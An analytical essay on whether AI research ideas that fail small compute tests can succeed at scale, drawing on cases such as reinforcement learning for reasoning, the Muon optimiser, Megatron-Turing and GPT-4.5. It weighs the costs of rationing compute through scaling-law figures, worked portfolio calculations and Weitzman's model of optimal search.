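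In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues revived the doubt about exploration. They found that base models given enough attempts solved as many problems as the trained versions, or more, which agrees with what Havrilla and colleagues had seen in Llama 2. The gain from training still matters, because a user who asks once wants the right answer on the first attempt. But reinforcement learning at these sizes may mostly make models use skills acquired in pretraining more reliably, which is another reason its value depends on the starting model.

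### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Once a model is above the threshold, the returns seem fairly predictable. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study them in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Unlike the loss in pretraining, performance followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. In simpler letters,

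R = s + (t − s)/(1 + (h/C)^q)

where R is the success rate after compute C, s the starting rate, t the ceiling, h the compute at which the model is halfway there, and q the steepness. Suppose s is 20%, t is 60% and q is 1. At a tenth of h the success rate is about 24%, at h it is 40%, and at ten times h it is 56%. A researcher who could afford only a tenth of h would see a gain of under 4 points, about what a noisy evaluation can produce by chance, from a method that eventually adds 40. Khatri and colleagues fitted such curves to the early part of training and predicted the results of runs as large as 100,000 chip-hours. This is good news for the trend rule, but the curve describes one model as training continues and does not show how the ceiling changes with model size.

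The gains from more reinforcement learning also level off. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, estimated from OpenAI's published charts that it takes about 100 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of ten times more thinking. He had to read the values off charts without full labels. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) points out that increases like OpenAI's tenfold jump in training compute from o1 to o3 cannot continue for long once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the rest of training. xAI said in July 2025 that its Grok 4 had already reached about that point.

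The gain can be expressed in the terms used for the other cases. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning training was worth about as much as ten times more pretraining compute, judging by benchmark scores. If that applied to DeepSeek-V3, matching what R1 achieved for about $300,000 would have required a training run costing an extra $50 million. This comparison holds only for tasks where reasoning helps, and it excludes the cost of using the model. On the 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote about 8,800 tokens per answer and had a success rate of 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote about 700 and had a success rate of 24.7%.

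No study has measured how this gain changes with the size of the training run. Forethought considers training on checkable answers probably the largest single recent advance in AI performance, and gives two reasons why a clean experiment is difficult. Reinforcement learning comes last in training, so its results depend on the data and on every earlier stage. Its main benefit may also be better performance on unfamiliar problems, which has no agreed measure.

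### What each rule would have recommended

In 2022, the result of the cut-off rule depends on the baseline. STaR beat fine-tuning on bare answers but lost to fine-tuning on human solutions, so a group that had human solutions would have dropped it for mathematics. The trend rule had only two data points, a failure with GPT-2 and a success with GPT-J, which were encouraging but too few to project from. Under the reserve rule, a group could have funded a trial on a much larger model. Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, already solved about a third of the MATH problems in one attempt that year, well above the threshold. But leading models could then handle only about 2,000 tokens, too few for the long reasoning that R1 later used, so the large trial might well have disappointed.

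In early 2024, a group applying the cut-off rule to GSM8K would have kept the idea, but few people would have thought the gain of about five points worth a large run. A group testing a general 7-billion-parameter model on AIME would have dropped the idea. The trend rule's result depended on the baseline, because the gain shrank with model size when the models had first learned from human solutions and grew when they had not. The reserve rule does best here. Researchers had already identified why the method failed in small models, and their explanation implied that larger models would do better. A run like R1-Zero's would have cost about 4% as much as training DeepSeek-V3. Any laboratory that had trained a model of similar quality could have afforded this, but in early 2024 there were few such laboratories, and their models were not yet as good as DeepSeek-V3.

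By 2025 all three rules favour the idea. The trend rule works well on models above the threshold, and the idea needs no reserve because a $30 experiment can demonstrate it. The cut-off rule could still lead a researcher to wrongly drop the idea after trying Countdown with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, when another researcher would have kept it after using 1.5 billion parameters.

DeepSeek's path does not fit any of the rules exactly. Its trials at 7 and 16 billion parameters failed, so it had no trend to extend, but it went on to 32 billion anyway. The release of o1 in September 2024 gave every team another reason to persist, because it showed that the method could work. A researcher in the spring of that year did not have this evidence, and one who had read the published results and had only a 7-billion-parameter model to work with would probably have chosen another project.

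## Expensive tests that disappointed and cheap tests that succeeded

All four cases are successes, so they show that an idea can do badly in a small test and well in a large run, but not how often this happens. Suppose 1,000 ideas fail small tests. If four of them would succeed at scale, a laboratory that gave every idea a large run would pay for 1,000 runs to get four successes. If 200 would succeed, the same policy might be worth the money. A historian could cite the same four famous successes in either case.

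Estimating how often an idea's value appears only in large-scale tests also requires counting the less famous outcomes: ideas that succeeded in small tests and kept succeeding, ideas whose early promise faded, ideas that failed at every size, and large runs that disappointed.

### What published advances cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) listed 36 techniques that Meta or DeepSeek used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each technique, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including the comparison runs. The total for the transformer was 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about $90 of chip time at the H800 speed and price assumed earlier.

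He also recorded the combined speed of the chips the researchers used, because some techniques need many chips but few operations. For example, a new way of splitting a calculation across thousands of chips doesn't change the mathematical result, so a few training steps are enough to test it. Nine of the 36 techniques used a negligible number of FLOP, mostly for this reason.

Barnett then asked how many of the techniques researchers could have developed under a government cap on compute. He found that about half would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training used, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-2's training used roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. That much compute would now cost about $4,300. Barnett concluded that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

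In Barnett's table, 13 of the 15 techniques that appeared before 2022 fit under the GPT-2 cap, but only 8 of the 21 later ones do. The later techniques that exceed it include DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design (1.2 × 10^23 FLOP), its compressed form of attention (1.6 × 10^23 FLOP), and the experiments behind Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling laws (about 10^23 FLOP). All five techniques that DeepSeek developed exceed the cap. Barnett counts each technique once, however much it helps, and leaves measuring the gains to future work.

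The finding about eight chips is weaker. Barnett could establish the hardware for only 23 of the techniques, and 14 of those used no more than eight chips. Of the 13 techniques whose hardware is unknown, 12 used more compute than GPT-2, so most of the 13 probably ran on more than eight chips. A group with eight chips could still have developed them more slowly, though eight H100s running at a quarter of peak speed would need almost two years to repeat the experiments behind DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design.

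Among techniques that used a significant amount of compute, FLOP per paper grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computation a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. But the rise since 2022 does not necessarily mean that good ideas have become more expensive to find, because researchers tend to use the chips they have. Barnett notes that scarcity would push them to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and perhaps look for different ideas. Because papers leave out failed and preliminary experiments, his totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed.

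He also notes that he counted only the research that introduced each technique. Only some of those papers tested the technique at scale, and later groups often validated it with far more compute. His count, he acknowledges, also leaves out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and all training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. The list has the same selection problem as the four cases, since a technique had to succeed to get into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3.

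Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and GPT-3, made a similar point from memory. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AlexNet took two graphics chips and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he likened to about two of today's. Barnett's figures suggest even less, a single machine whose eight chips had a combined speed below a tenth of one H100's. Patel replied that the transformer became famous only because people validated it "at higher and higher levels of compute", and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever had an interest in the argument, because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Still, both descriptions fit the transformer, since Sutskever was describing its first experiments and Patel its later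 validation.

### Cheap tests that succeeded

Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention are ordinary examples of small tests that succeeded. Barnett estimates that the work behind rotary embeddings took about 10^20 FLOP and FlashAttention 6 × 10^20, or roughly $200 and $1,400 of chip time today. Josephson reported a combined gain of about 3.5x and said it came from a model of 165 million parameters. In the current version of the paper by Sanderson and colleagues, that figure (3.48x) comes from their model of about 50 million parameters, and the combined gain on their larger model of about 110 million was 1.80x.

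Both figures depend on a weak starting point and short runs. FlashAttention saves no FLOP, so the 1.06x gain that Sanderson and colleagues measured on the smaller model gives a rough idea of the noise. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay whose writer disclaims expertise in training language models, uses Gundlach and colleagues' work to reach a lower figure, less than 1.5x in total for five refinements that include rotary embeddings and improved normalization. The two comparisons start from different networks, and these ideas are not as important as the transformer itself in either one. They are worth having because they cost almost nothing to test and nearly everyone can use them.

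Small gains like these add up. The same essay describes nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy trained for $73 in three hours on eight H100s. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, and Karpathy estimates that training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. The essay's rough guess is that 6x of this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from more efficient use of the chips and 8x from better training text. By that estimate, most of the saving beyond hardware came from improvements that people could develop on small models.

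The clearest recent case of success in a cheap test is Muon, an optimiser that grew out of a contest. Karpathy had published a program that trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 in 45 minutes on eight H100s. Entrants compete to reach that loss faster on the same chips. According to a copy of the record table on Ecosyste.ms, tuning the learning rate and adding rotary embeddings cut the time to 31.4 minutes, and switching to Muon cut it to 24.9. At $2 a chip-hour, the Muon run cost about $7.

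Muon is an optimiser that changes how training adjusts each table of weights. It starts with a table, M, of the changes computed by backpropagation, averaged over recent steps. This table can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, which separates the directions of change from their strengths, Σ. A few directions are often far stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update mostly changes the weights along those few. Muon keeps the directions but sets every strength to 1, which gives the update UVᵀ. For example, two directions with strengths 10 and 0.1 count equally in Muon's update, whereas the second would otherwise have a hundredth of the first's influence. The exact split is slow to compute, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

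Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, reported results from still smaller tests. Muon cut the time needed to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 on one A100 chip. They also matched the largest GPT-2 with $175 of compute. In a speedrun contest, unlike an ordinary small test, each entrant has to beat a record that other people have already tuned, so a new idea can't win merely because its inventor neglected the baseline. The blogger varunneal quotes Keller Jordan, Muon's lead developer, as saying "I only trust speedruns" to explain why papers about new optimisers don't convince him.

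The contest did not test large models, and Muon needed changes before it worked in them. According to *MuonAll* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot added weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and adjusted the update size for each group of parameters. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot later used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that training ran over 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. With about 32 billion parameters active per token, that run took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, around a million times the compute of the contest run.

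Muon's advocates claim that it reaches the same loss as AdamW in about half the steps. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the company Essential AI, found a saving of only 10% to 15% in tokens, though the advantage held or grew as the batches got larger. Large runs use large batches, so a small test might understate the benefit. Even a 1.1x gain would be worth having in a run that costs millions of dollars. All three rules would have kept Muon based on the contest result.

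Researchers are now refining Muon in the same way. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) proposed reducing weight decay along with the learning rate during training. This let a mixture-of-experts model with 932 million parameters reach the ordinary version's best loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. The saving generally grew with model size, from 72 million to 932 million parameters, which is the kind of evidence the trend rule requires. The largest run used perhaps $900 of compute, and it is still unknown whether the gain would survive another thousandfold increase.

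### Large runs that disappointed

Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021. It had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and followed the same advice from Kaplan and colleagues to put most extra compute into a larger model. It trained on 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3. Five months later DeepMind presented Chinchilla, which was an eighth of the size and trained on five times as much text. The table compares scores that Hoffmann and colleagues collected for the three models, with no examples in the prompt. HellaSwag and Winogrande test common sense. The compute figures assume six FLOP per parameter per token, except GPT-3's, which is the published total.

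| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 76.2% | 78.9% | 70.2% |
| Megatron-Turing | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 76.6% | 80.2% | 73.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 77.4% | 80.8% | 74.9% |

Megatron-Turing used nearly three times GPT-3's compute and scored less than three points higher on each test, a gap small enough that a different choice of training text could account for some of it. Chinchilla did better than Megatron-Turing with about two thirds of the compute, and was far cheaper to run.

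Defenders of the project can point to its engineering. Smith, Patwary and colleagues' January 2022 account of the run is largely about how to train such a model on thousands of chips. The techniques for splitting the model's layers and weights among chips came from the two companies' earlier work, and several appear in Barnett's list of innovations behind Llama 3. The developers had also followed the best published scaling law. But Barnett's estimate of the compute used by the scaling experiments that corrected this law is about an eighth of Megatron-Turing's training compute. A laboratory that had used that much compute on a wider range of medium-sized runs might have found the mistake first.

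OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model for chat. The training run, which probably cost at least $130 million, produced a clear gain in factual knowledge. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. It solved 36.7% of the math problems on AIME 2024, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, but o3-mini, a much smaller model that OpenAI had trained to reason, solved 87.3%. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. In April OpenAI said it would stop offering the model to developers in July because the cheaper GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many key tasks.

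Whether GPT-4.5 failed depends on the comparison. Alex Paino said on an OpenAI panel that the team behind GPT-4.5 had aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, measured in effective compute, and had reached that goal. Pretraining may therefore have delivered about what its scaling law predicted. The mathematics score also understates the case for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had not yet given it the reasoning training that o3-mini had received, and presented larger pretrained models as a better foundation for that training. GPT-4.5 disappointed because of its price. Reinforcement learning had just produced large gains for a small fraction of pretraining cost, and users had little reason to pay 30 times more for a model that did worse on hard problems.

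Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is the least documented of the three. In April 2025 Meta described it as a mixture-of-experts model, still in training, with nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active per token. Meta claimed it already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. If Meta trained it on all 30 trillion tokens of the data mixture described for Llama 4, pretraining took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and cost around $120 million, on the assumptions used for the other models. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July the New York Times reported that Meta's new AI leaders had discussed abandoning it.

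Meta still used Behemoth as a teacher for the smaller Llama 4 Maverick and said that this substantially improved Maverick's quality, though nobody outside the company could check by how much. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, blamed Behemoth's failure on several design choices, including a change partway through training in how the model assigned tokens to experts. It also blamed poor internal tests of which ideas would hold up at scale. If that account is right, Behemoth failed because Meta introduced unproven changes together in a very large run, whereas DeepSeek had moved to that scale in steps. The failure would then be weak evidence about large mixtures of experts in general.

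All three runs extended methods that had already done well in smaller models, rather than ideas that had failed small tests, so they are better evidence about the limits of the trend rule than about the reserve rule. GPT-3 relied on the same scaling law, but its developers were aiming at few-shot learning. Megatron-Turing had no comparable goal and mostly offered more of what GPT-3 already did.

### Gains that faded with scale

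Some ideas pass small tests because they make up for a shortage that large runs don't have. The layer-by-layer pretraining that Hinton's group introduced in 2006 helped deep networks start learning when labelled data was scarce. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio found that rectifier networks could do as well without pretraining when they had a large labelled data set. AlexNet later used the same activation function and no pretraining.

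Data filtering may be going the same way. Developers usually train language models on text from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, after removing most of it as low quality. This clearly works in small and medium-sized runs. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained several sizes of Google's Gemma 3 design on 172 billion tokens, and models trained on text chosen by a filter did significantly better on eight standard tasks than models trained on randomly chosen text.

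Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested what happens when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They then trained models of up to a billion parameters on the full sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text as many times as needed. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to catch up with most of the models trained on filtered text. At 330 million or more, it beat all five once training had run long enough, and it overtook them earlier in bigger models.

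The researchers suggest that a large enough network can learn from poor text without letting it interfere with what it learns from good text. They tested this by adding documents with the words in random order to the training data. The smallest model got worse, but the 330-million-parameter model improved in most cases after about 11 billion tokens of training, apparently because shuffled documents still show which words occur together. Adding strings of random letters also hurt small models, but larger ones mostly learned to ignore them.

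A researcher with a small budget would therefore choose a filter, and for most purposes would be right. The larger the pool of text, the more compute it takes for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through 670 million tokens before unfiltered text won, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. Extending these results to an entire archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues projected that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text near 10^30 FLOP. They put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 2,000 times less. They also trained only dense models, without the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and judged them mainly by loss on three collections of text. So filtering has lost its advantage on small pools, but on the full web it remains a good idea at every scale anyone can now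 afford.

### Sorting the outcomes

The table sorts examples by how they did in a small test and what they proved to be worth in a large run.

| | High value in large runs | Little value in large runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Good small test** | The transformer; mixture-of-experts models; rotary embeddings; Muon | Layer-by-layer training; data filtering, when compute is plentiful and text is scarce; Kaplan and colleagues' rule for model size |
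| **Bad small test** | The Vision Transformer, if trained only on ImageNet; GPT-3's arithmetic; reinforcement learning for reasoning, on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model | Adding random strings to the training text; prompting GPT-3 to compare the meanings of a word in two sentences |

Where an idea belongs often depends on what we choose to measure. Multi-query attention belongs in the bottom right if judged by training loss, at least at the sizes Sanderson and colleagues tried, but in the top left if judged by how fast it generates text. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o but may still have been a poor use of money. Behemoth can't be placed with confidence because Meta didn't release the evidence.

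Examples for the bottom right are hard to find, because few people pay for a large run of something that failed a small one, and fewer publish the result. Even a documented failure may not be final, since a larger model may succeed. GPT-3 did no better than chance at comparing word meanings at any of its eight sizes, and neither did Chinchilla. But Wei and colleagues reported in their paper on emergent abilities that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, beat chance.

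The number of entries in each cell does not give a success rate, because people chose which ideas to write about and laboratories chose which to fund. Ideas in the top row are also easier to find, since a good small test makes a publishable paper. At most, the table shows that small tests can identify useful ideas, such as Muon and rotary embeddings, which are both used in current models, but do not reliably identify the ideas that matter most.

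No cell includes the expensive ideas that nobody tried. If a researcher drops an idea after a bad small test, or never starts because the first informative run would cost too much, there is usually no paper and no later success to prompt anyone to look back. Some of these ideas come to light as prices fall. Plain deep networks had a poor reputation for years before Cireşan and colleagues trained theirs for five days on a consumer graphics card, and that reputation might have lasted if the group had stopped after an hour. An idea that needs a hundred-million-dollar run today will have to wait much longer for a test that a small group can afford, and by then researchers may have forgotten it.

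## What neglecting expensive ideas costs

The argument that rationing compute is a costly mistake rests on four premises:

1. Much past progress in AI came from ideas whose gains grow with compute.
2. A researcher who rationed compute would have dropped those ideas.
3. Neither a rival nor cheaper hardware would soon have revived them.
4. The loss was larger than the compute saved.

All four have to be true, and the evidence for them is uneven.

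### How much progress came from ideas whose gains grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360x gain in training efficiency over an LSTM by 2023. Because gains multiply, it makes sense to divide the credit by counting doublings, and 3,360x is about 11.7 doublings. The move from LSTMs to transformers (352x) and the correction of Kaplan's rule for model size (3.7x) account for 10.4 of them, or 88%, and both gains grow with scale. The other changes they count contribute a combined 2.6x, including a 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models that does not grow with scale.

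The 88% figure relies on long extrapolations, but the two changes still supplied most of the doublings when the researchers made the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents a quarter wider or narrower. An earlier estimate by other researchers, based on published results for many models, put the total gain at 22,000x, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. If that factor came entirely from ideas with constant gains, such as better training text, the two changes' share would fall from 88% to 72%.

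Forethought used the same work to estimate how fast efficiency would have improved if training runs had never grown. Its figures come from an earlier version of the paper, in which efficiency improved 21,400x between 2017 and 2025. At a fixed 10^18 FLOP, it improved only 155x. Efficiency therefore doubled about every seven months with the actual growth in compute, and about every 13 months at fixed compute. A different fixed amount would give a different rate, and the paper's current totals are lower.

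Nearly all of the fixed-compute gain came from the transformer. The earlier version estimated the transformer's gain at about 6x at 10^15 FLOP and 28x at 10^17, which implies roughly 60x at 10^18. That leaves about 2.6x for all other ideas combined over eight years, or one doubling every six years. At 10^16 FLOP, according to Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold they attribute to hardware.

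The first premise is therefore probably true of pretraining, but a growing gain doesn't always come from a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because each year's models are larger. Relative to dense transformers, their gain is a constant 2x. Much of the measured progress since 2017 comes from one old idea, the transformer, whose advantage grows as budgets rise. A laboratory that neglects new ideas today still gets that progress, because it already uses transformers.

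### What a rationing researcher would have missed

The 88% figure overstates how much progress rationing would have prevented. The transformer, which accounted for 72% of the doublings, was already far ahead in tiny runs, so even the cut-off rule would have kept it. The correction of Kaplan's rule, which accounted for 1.9 of the 11.7 doublings (16%), is a better example of an idea whose value doesn't show in small tests.

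This account leaves out reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that it was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which would add 3.3 doublings, and a researcher with a small model in early 2024 would probably have passed it over. Including it brings the total to 15 doublings, about a third of which a researcher who strictly rationed compute would have missed. This total is only a rough guide because it mixes training loss with benchmark scores and omits GPT-3's few-shot learning, which has no agreed value in compute.

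The other cases partly support the premise. Neural networks had passed a cheap test by 2010, and mixture-of-experts models had passed one by 2017. Few-shot learning would have passed the trend rule but failed the cut-off rule. Rationing by the cut-off rule therefore does much more damage than by the trend rule, but neither would have discarded most of the field's progress.

These estimates cover only ideas that somebody eventually tested at scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms hurt performance in small runs but would help in large ones. Because of the selection problem described earlier, nobody knows how many such ideas researchers have abandoned.

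### How long a neglected idea stays neglected

An abandoned idea is rarely lost for good. Someone else may try it, or chips may become cheap enough for a small group to test it. Once a laboratory adopts the idea, it gets the full gain from then on, so the loss from neglect is the progress missed in the meantime.

The computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. If budgets stayed fixed, an idea that needs ten times more compute than anyone will pay for would wait nearly nine years, and one that needs a thousand times more would wait 26. Budgets have grown much faster than prices have fallen. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, which cuts the waits to about 20 months and five years. The longer waits would apply if regulation or shortages of chips or energy stopped spending from growing. Gundlach and colleagues warn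 that such limits would make ideas harder to discover as well as less rewarding to use.

Rising compute also makes a neglected idea easier to recognise, because the gain from it eventually grows so large that even a crude test reveals it. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that offers a 3x gain today but might offer 100x if found later, when runs are larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of today's designs over LSTMs grows 63% a year. At that rate, a gain would grow more than tenfold in five years.

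Rivals can follow a breakthrough within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute than o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and its speculative guess for o1 is 4 × 10^25. The essay suggests that a breakthrough encourages rivals partly by proving that the result is possible.

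These examples show how far a laboratory that rations will trail one that does not, but in both, someone had already paid for the large run and announced the result. If every laboratory drops an idea, there is no result to imitate, and the wait could be years. Rationing may therefore delay a single company by a few months and the whole field by much longer. Imitation also gives companies less reason to go first, since the one that validates an expensive idea pays the full price and its rivals can share the benefit within months.

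Copying takes compute too. Even a laboratory that knew exactly what to do would need a new training run, which Epoch AI estimates would take about three months. Companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can copy others. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, partly because the richest laboratories also copy from the poorer ones.

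Because laboratories differ, they are somewhat less likely to all neglect the same idea. Epoch AI suggests that companies with little compute have more reason to gamble on unproven ways of saving it, while those with the largest training runs tend to keep to proven methods because a failed run costs them more. An idea that OpenAI considers too risky may therefore appeal to DeepSeek. This makes the third premise doubtful for ideas that save compute and can be tested for a few million dollars. The premise is more plausible when an idea's first informative run costs $100 million, because only a handful of companies could afford to revive it.

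### A worked portfolio

Whether neglecting an idea that takes a lot of compute to test loses more than it saves depends on how likely the idea is to work and how else the compute could be used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one idea takes 1 unit of compute to test and has a 20% chance of a 1.2x gain, while another takes 50 units and has a 5% chance of a 10x gain. A 1.2x gain is 0.263 doublings and a 10x gain is 3.32, so the expected gains are 0.053 and 0.166 doublings.

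The laboratory might instead run a scouting test, which costs 5 units and shows whether the expensive idea works. It would pay for the 50-unit full run only if the test succeeds, which happens 5% of the time, so the expected cost is 5 + 0.05 × 50 = 7.5 units.

| Option | Expected cost (units) | Expected doublings | Doublings per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap idea | 1 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Expensive idea, full run at once | 50 | 0.166 | 0.003 |
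| Expensive idea, scouting test first | 7.5 | 0.166 | 0.022 |

A laboratory with a fixed budget should start with cheap ideas, which return nearly 16 times as much per unit of budget as going straight to the full run of the expensive idea. Running the scouting test first reduces that advantage to 2.4 times. To match the cheap ideas, the expensive one would need a 79% chance of success without the test, or 38% with it.

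Cheap ideas succeed less often as researchers use up the best ones. Once their success rate falls below about 8%, scouting the expensive idea becomes the better use of compute. If the rate halves with every 40 ideas tried, that happens after about 50 ideas. It happens sooner if gains overlap. In Gundlach and colleagues' combined test, overlap removed about a third of the expected doublings. If cheap ideas lose that much of their value and the expensive one does not, the threshold rises to about 12.5%.

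The fourth premise is therefore too weak to show that rationing is a mistake. If the laboratory's main training run takes 100 units of compute, it could get one doubling by using another 100, so a doubling is worth roughly 100 units. Refusing to scout an idea that needs a lot of compute to test saves 7.5 units and gives up an expected 16.6. The loss exceeds the compute saved, but the same 7.5 units would return about 39 if used on ideas that need little compute to test. The laboratory is right to drop the compute-heavy idea for as long as lighter ideas this good remain.

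The result in this example depends mostly on the scouting test, and a real test would make mistakes. If it missed 20% of the good ideas and wrongly approved 10% of the bad ones, the return would fall from 0.022 to 0.011 doublings per unit, and cheap ideas would stay ahead until their success rate fell to about 4%. A test is worthless if it is run below the threshold at which an idea starts to work. DeepSeek's trials of reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model were a scouting test of this kind.

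*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that screening ideas before running full experiments improves results. It studied AI agents that can propose many more machine-learning experiments than they can run. Without help in choosing, the agent averaged 0.684 on a set of research tasks. A language model that predicted the most promising candidates from their plans and code raised the score to 0.711, and one that could also run small pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. Much of the improvement therefore came without pilots. The benchmark tasks were far smaller than a frontier training run, so the results do not show that pilots can identify ideas that work only at scale.

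### Searching for the single best idea

Ranking ideas by gain per unit of compute suits a laboratory that can combine every success. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a different problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an uncertain prize and a cost of opening, and will keep only the best prize. Weitzman gave each box a reservation value z, the certain prize that would leave the searcher indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box. With cost c and uncertain prize x, z solves

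c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where E means the average over possible prizes. The best policy is to open boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and to stop when the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation value of every unopened box.

Suppose a doubling is worth V units of compute. The cheap idea has a 20% chance of a prize of 0.263V, so its reservation value z satisfies 1 = 0.2 × (0.263V − z), which gives z = 0.263V − 5. For the expensive idea with a scouting test, the prize is 3.32V minus the 50 units for the full run, and z = 3.32V − 150. The scouted idea is the better one to try first whenever V is above about 47. At V = 100, the value assumed above, its reservation value is 182 and the cheap idea's is 21. Without the scouting test, the expensive idea is the better one to try first only when V is above about 325.

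So the order reverses, although the costs and chances are the same. When only the largest gain counts, a 1.2x gain adds nothing once the laboratory has a 10x gain, so it is worth looking early for a large success, even an unlikely one. This applies to ideas that compete for the same place in a model, as LSTMs and transformers did. An optimiser and a normalization method can be used together, so it is better to rank such ideas by gain per unit of cost. Much of the dispute over expensive ideas may depend on whether people expect the next large advance to replace current methods or add to them.

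Both calculations assume that the laboratory knows the odds. In practice, nobody can tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance, and at 1% the scouted idea's return falls to 0.006 doublings per unit. The calculations also leave out the size of the budget. A laboratory with 50 units left could run ten scouting tests but would not have enough left for the full run if one succeeded. Neither calculation includes what the laboratory learns from a failed large run, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together, or any growth in the gain after the laboratory adopts the idea.

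Counting in doublings also favours small gains. A laboratory with a 100-unit run would need 900 extra units to match the expensive idea's 10x gain through scale alone, and 20 to match the cheap idea's 1.2x gain. Measured in units saved, scouting the expensive idea returns 6 units for each one spent, and scouting the cheap idea returns 4. Few laboratories would spend the 900 units, so doublings are probably the safer measure, but the choice of measure can change which idea ranks higher.

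### When labour is plentiful and compute is scarce

AI systems now do some of the work of AI researchers. A company can run more copies of them far more easily than it can build data centres, so it may soon have many more ideas than it can test. Better judgement about which ideas to test would raise the success rate of those that need little compute, which would be a reason to keep working on them. But AI agents might also use up the good ones sooner, or design preliminary tests that take less compute, and either would be a reason to test expensive ideas earlier.

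Economists have not settled how far labour can replace compute. They usually measure this by the elasticity of substitution, or how readily a company swaps one input for another as their prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, more labour can keep making up for fixed compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute eventually caps the rate of progress, however many researchers there are.

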